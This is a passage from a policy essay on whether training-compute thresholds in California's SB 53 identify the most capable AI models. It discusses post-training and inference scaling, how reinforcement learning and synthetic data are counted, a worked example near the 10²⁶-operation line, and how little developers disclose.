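| AlphaZero's method, many simulators | doubtful: no self-supervision and perhaps too few parameters | yes, if costly enough | probably |
| Tiny Recursive Model, puzzles only | no | yes, if costly enough | no |

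SB 1047 would have covered a $100 million chess program that could not hurt anyone. SB 53 does not cover that program, and its wording fits systems that learn from video or from varied practice reasonably well. The critics are right that the order would have been hard to apply to the many-simulator system, but SB 53 probably would not be.

A successor to Evo 2 would be more worrying. SB 53's list of catastrophic risks begins with expert-level help in making biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A DNA model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations might be able to give such help, yet its developer could dispute that it meets any of the three conditions for a foundation model. Evo 2 learned by predicting the next item in a sequence, as a language model does, but its coverage under the definition is uncertain because the sequences were DNA.

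## Whether training compute still identifies the most capable models

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is useful only if the models above it are mostly the ones lawmakers worry about. For years that was a reasonable assumption. Transformer's defence of compute thresholds relied partly on the observation that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. That pattern has since become less consistent, and developers now do a lot of computing that a count of training operations can miss.

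### Hooker's doubts in 2024

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) was an early and detailed criticism of the thresholds, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Sara Hooker then headed the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models. Executive Order 14110 was still in force when the paper appeared, and by Hooker's account no deployed model had reached the order's threshold.

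Hooker's evidence was mostly about small models catching up with large ones. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, and Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score from a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She credited better data, fine-tuning and training on the outputs of larger models. She also expected a new architecture to change the relationship between compute and performance again, which could make any existing threshold irrelevant.

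These comparisons are weaker evidence against counting operations than against counting parameters. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND formula. A model with 176 billion parameters trained on less than 680 billion tokens would have used fewer operations. Some of the small models that beat large ones may therefore have had more training compute. All of these models were also trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the comparisons don't show what would happen near the threshold.

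Hooker proposed a threshold that would move each year to cover a set percentile of newly released models, and an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a summary for policymakers, also asks for clearer rules on how to count operations. Cohere had a commercial interest in the debate, and Aya is one of its models, but the request for counting rules remains sound.

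### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI supplied a better test in 2025. It released GPT-4.5 in February and GPT-5 in August. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the newer model very likely took less computing to train, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much as the one before. Had GPT-5 kept to that pattern, its pretraining would have needed about 10²⁷ operations, by the estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

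The explanation is post-training. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything afterwards. Around September 2024, they found ways to make reinforcement learning effective at a much larger scale, which produced the "reasoning models" that work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training can cut its pretraining spending to $20 million, leave post-training unchanged, and get the same result. Epoch AI warns that the estimate rests on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

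An informal analysis, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, implies that GPT-4.5 took about 3–6 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If OpenAI got the full tenfold saving, the better model that replaced it would have taken about 3–6 × 10²⁵, and a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would cover GPT-4.5 but miss its replacement. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether this happened, because "less than GPT-4.5" could still mean more than 10²⁶ operations.

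Compute was still a decent guide to capability when developers kept to the same training methods. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, another informal analysis, used eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. Meta released them within eight months, so its methods had little time to improve. GPT-4.5 did about as well as the trend predicted, or slightly better. A legal threshold, however, applies to models from different companies and different years, whose training methods vary.

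OpenAI also had temporary reasons to choose a smaller model. Experiments with reinforcement learning are slower and more expensive on a large model, and suitable training problems take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he thought that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that it saw this as a disaster. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

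That forecast is hard to check. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there are few or no public estimates of training compute for that year's leading closed models. The best evidence is therefore about a year old.

The estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is one of the largest available. Epoch AI put the model's training cost at around $500 million. That would buy roughly 7 × 10²⁶ operations at Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million per 10²⁶, although that price is rough and Epoch AI may have counted costs differently.

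A footnote in Epoch AI's article may be a bigger problem for the threshold than GPT-5 is. According to the footnote, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over the same period, the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold in total, but some of the resulting models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat smaller rivals. In 2024 the California Assembly's privacy committee put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the threshold. Three times that is 3 × 10²⁵, so several of the best models of early 2025 were probably well below the threshold.

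### How fast the threshold loses its meaning

If developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. Estimates of the yearly reduction vary considerably, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What improved | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | reinforcement learning for reasoning models | about 10 times less pretraining for the same performance |
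| Hooker, citing Davidson and colleagues | techniques applied after training, such as longer reasoning | gains of 5 to 20 times |
| *How to update if pre-training is dead* | mixture-of-experts designs that use few of their parameters at a time | about 2 times more from the same operations |

Multiplying these figures together would double-count the benefit of letting a model reason at length, which the first two both include. None of them is an annual rate.

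The uncertainty grows quickly over time. Suppose developers become g times more efficient each year. After t years, the computing needed to match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations is:

C = 10²⁶ / gᵗ

After two years, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations if training efficiency doubles every year, and 10²⁴ if it improves tenfold every year. An official who wanted to keep the threshold at the same level of ability would have to choose between figures that differ by a factor of 25.

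For this reason, Heim and Koessler thought that "effective compute" deserved more study. This measure adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the algorithms, so an efficient run counts for more than a wasteful one of the same size. It would solve the problem in principle, but someone would have to estimate the adjustment for every new method, which would make the measure much less objective than a simple count of operations.

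Capable open models can fall far below the legal threshold. *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models from 2025, each took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, around a thirtieth of the threshold. GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times as much. Even after adjusting for the open models' more efficient design, GPT-4.5 had an estimated 70 to 140 times as much effective compute, yet OpenAI soon replaced it.

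Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* discusses models small enough to run on a personal computer and predicts that frontier abilities will be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so such models can be far below the threshold. Benchmarks may overstate their abilities, especially if they were trained on a larger model's answers, and a small model that matches last year's best model on a test may still lack its most dangerous abilities.

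A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and that the number added would grow each year. Many of these would no longer be at the frontier, so regulators could have to supervise dozens of unremarkable models while a better one stayed below the threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of unremarkable models covered but make it more likely that a better one is missed.

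### Inference compute

Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it work for longer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, considers this a serious problem for compute thresholds. He writes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model trained with less compute than the threshold might become as powerful as one above it if its user paid for enough inference.

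A rough calculation shows why the threshold would miss this. A model with 200 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 4 × 10¹⁴. If the model works 10,000 times as long, the answer takes 4 × 10¹⁸. A training run at the threshold uses as many operations as 25 million of these longer answers, so a criminal who needed one very good answer would add almost nothing to any plausible count of operations.

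The benefit of extra inference compute depends on the model. Ord points to published results on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, in which performance kept improving as inference compute rose by a factor of 10,000. But he expects older models to plateau, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might not be able to make good use of most of it without a lot of research. Hooker cites a more modest estimate, a gain of 5 to 20 times. If that gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by the same factor, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

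Including inference in the threshold would be difficult because whether a model was covered would depend on how long each customer ran it. Ord tentatively suggests keeping 10²⁶ for pretraining and adding a smaller figure for some other systems. Presumably the smaller figure would apply only to systems that use a lot of inference, since otherwise it would replace the larger one.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025, revised version) emphasizes where the extra inference takes place. A customer may use it to get a better answer, or the developer may use it internally as part of training the next model. SB 53 almost certainly doesn't count the customer's inference. It is less clear whether the law counts the developer's, and the answer now matters for nearly every leading model.

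### Which operations SB 53 counts

SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. One estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter is that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. The growth can't last, but it makes Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining seem outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still says that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of pretraining compute, which may be true of a small adjustment to a finished model but not of the training behind a reasoning model.

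#### Attempts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, writing an attempt takes about 2N operations per token and learning from it about 6N, where N is the number of active parameters. If the developer trains on every attempt, writing accounts for a quarter of the total. If it keeps only one attempt in ten, writing accounts for more than three quarters:

2N / (2N + 0.1 × 6N) ≈ 77%

California's statute counts computing used for reinforcement learning. The better reading is that this includes the computing used to write attempts, because there would be nothing to reinforce without them, although a developer could argue that writing an attempt is inference and that only the learning is training. Failed attempts count too, because the training program uses them to determine what to make less likely or which attempts to discard. If a second model grades the attempts, its operations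 are probably also part of reinforcement learning, though the statute's wording is less clear on this.

#### Synthetic data

Developers also use existing models to write text for pretraining, and SB 53 doesn't say whether the compute used to write it counts toward the new model's total. A fair argument for leaving it out is that if the developer had bought the same text from a publisher, nobody would count the operations of the publisher's computers. But the compute a model uses to write its own attempts during reinforcement learning does count, and it seems arbitrary to exclude the compute for similar text because another model wrote it a month earlier.

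Epoch AI raises the larger question of whether a small model's total should include the computing used to train a large model that writes its training data. Under California's wording, it probably should not, for the same reason that a distilled model's total leaves out the computing used to train its teacher.

In the framework it published to comply with SB 53, xAI (2025) describes measures to stop outsiders from extracting its models' reasoning on a large scale. The company explains that distilling this reasoning can quickly reproduce advanced capabilities with far less computing than the original system needed.

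#### An example near the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. An earlier model from the same company, with 1 trillion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, wrote 5 trillion of those tokens. In reinforcement learning, the new model then writes 25 trillion tokens of attempts, and the company trains it on the best fifth.

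| Operations | Calculation | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Learning from the best attempts | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Writing all the attempts | 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.04 × 10²⁶ |
| Writing the synthetic text | 2 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹²) | 10²⁵ | 1.14 × 10²⁶ |
| Training the larger model | 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.34 × 10²⁶ |

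If only learning counts, the model is 16% below the threshold. Including the attempts puts it 4% above, and adding the larger model's training puts it at more than twice the threshold. The most natural reading of SB 53 counts everything up to the third row, so the new model would narrowly qualify as a frontier model.

Even the first row depends on how operations are counted. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. This can add up to 2N operations per token, so the chips perform up to 8N instead of the 6N in the formula. A run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations by the formula could be 1.2 × 10²⁶ on the hardware. Hooker says a rule should specify, among other details, whether it counts theoretical or hardware operations. SB 53's reference to computing power "used" favours the hardware count, although a company near the threshold would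 probably prefer the formula.

#### Several models together

Hooker also asks how to count a system made of several models. SB 53 applies its threshold to a foundation model, in the singular. A company could train ten specialists with 2 × 10²⁵ operations each and have a router send each question to the right one. The total of 2 × 10²⁶ would exceed the threshold, but none of the ten would be a frontier model. California would have to argue that the whole system is one AI model, and the company would reply that it trained each model separately.

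The answer may change if the company merges the ten specialists by averaging their parameters. The merged model is made directly from all ten, so it looks like a material modification of each, and there is a good case for adding up their training operations. A small technical choice could therefore put the same training over the compute threshold.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate the counting of training compute less than Hooker suggests. The total adds up every operation performed in training, so it already includes each sub-network's share. Hooker asks whether to count the computing for every sub-network or only for those active when the model answers. That question is harder only when a company trains the sub-networks separately and joins them later, much like the merged specialists.

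### What developers disclose

Companies have to settle these questions for themselves, and SB 53 doesn't require them to publish the answer. According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a transparency report must include the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part, but Goodwin doesn't list training compute as a requirement for any developer.

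The companies' frameworks are no more specific. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), covers "frontier models as defined under the TFAIA" (SB 53), but doesn't name those models or give an operation count for any of them. OpenAI acknowledges that this framework depends on legal compute thresholds, unlike its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. The company must therefore have some way of deciding which models qualify, but readers can't see how it counts reinforcement learning or synthetic data.

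xAI takes a simpler approach and applies its framework to "xAI's AI models, such as Grok". Its section on scope has no compute test. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) refers to "our frontier models", again without a count or a list.

None of this breaks the law. But when a company publishes a report on a new model, an outsider can't tell whether the model has passed 10²⁶ operations or the company is being careful. Nor can an outsider tell, when there is no report, whether the company counted the operations correctly. Outside estimates are of limited help because Epoch AI's usually cover only the final training run and become rarer as companies publish less about their models.

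Even informed observers disagree about whether any model meets the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current foundation model does, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, count three models above it. Their chart uses Epoch AI's data, and the three appear to be Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Shen and Lim are much more likely to be right, since even Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, was within a factor of three of the threshold.

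### Whether the filter catches the leading firms

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer much of this criticism by treating the threshold as a first filter, which doesn't need to rank models correctly. It only has to cover the few companies most likely to build something dangerous, and those companies have far more computing power than anyone else. A model's final training run may understate how much its developer has. OpenAI's annual spending on research computing was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so it probably used more computing to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A company with that much computing power is likely to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations eventually.

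On the public estimates from 2025, though, training compute identifies the most capable models only moderately well. The three models that Shen and Lim list above the threshold come from OpenAI and xAI. None come from Anthropic or Google, although any ranking of the leading developers that year would have included at least one of them. A model from Anthropic or Google may have passed the threshold without anyone outside the company estimating its compute. SB 53 also covers developers that have started a training run above the threshold but not finished it, so a company can qualify before it has a finished model.

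Anthropic, at least, treats itself as covered. It refers to "frontier AI developers like ourselves" and has published a framework for complying with SB 53. Brookings estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That looks like a sensible list of large American developers, but it conflicts with Brookings's own statement that no model meets the threshold. The threshold seems to work for these companies partly because they don't contest it, which may change if compliance becomes more expensive.

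The group is smaller than the set of companies that have said they take catastrophic risk seriously. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published safety policies. If the estimates for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 are roughly right, those models would need more than 30 times as much training compute to qualify. A definition meant to identify the richest developers will miss a competitor that spends less and stays a few months behind them.

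The reply also fits the July 2025 version of SB 53 better than the enacted one, because the enacted version covers a model only if that model itself passes the threshold. If OpenAI qualified because of GPT-4.5 and then released a better model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, SB 53 would not require a transparency report for the better model.

For now, the companies' own choices partly close this gap. xAI's framework isn't limited to models above the threshold. OpenAI's also covers models that pose systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, where the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, so it would probably include such a model.
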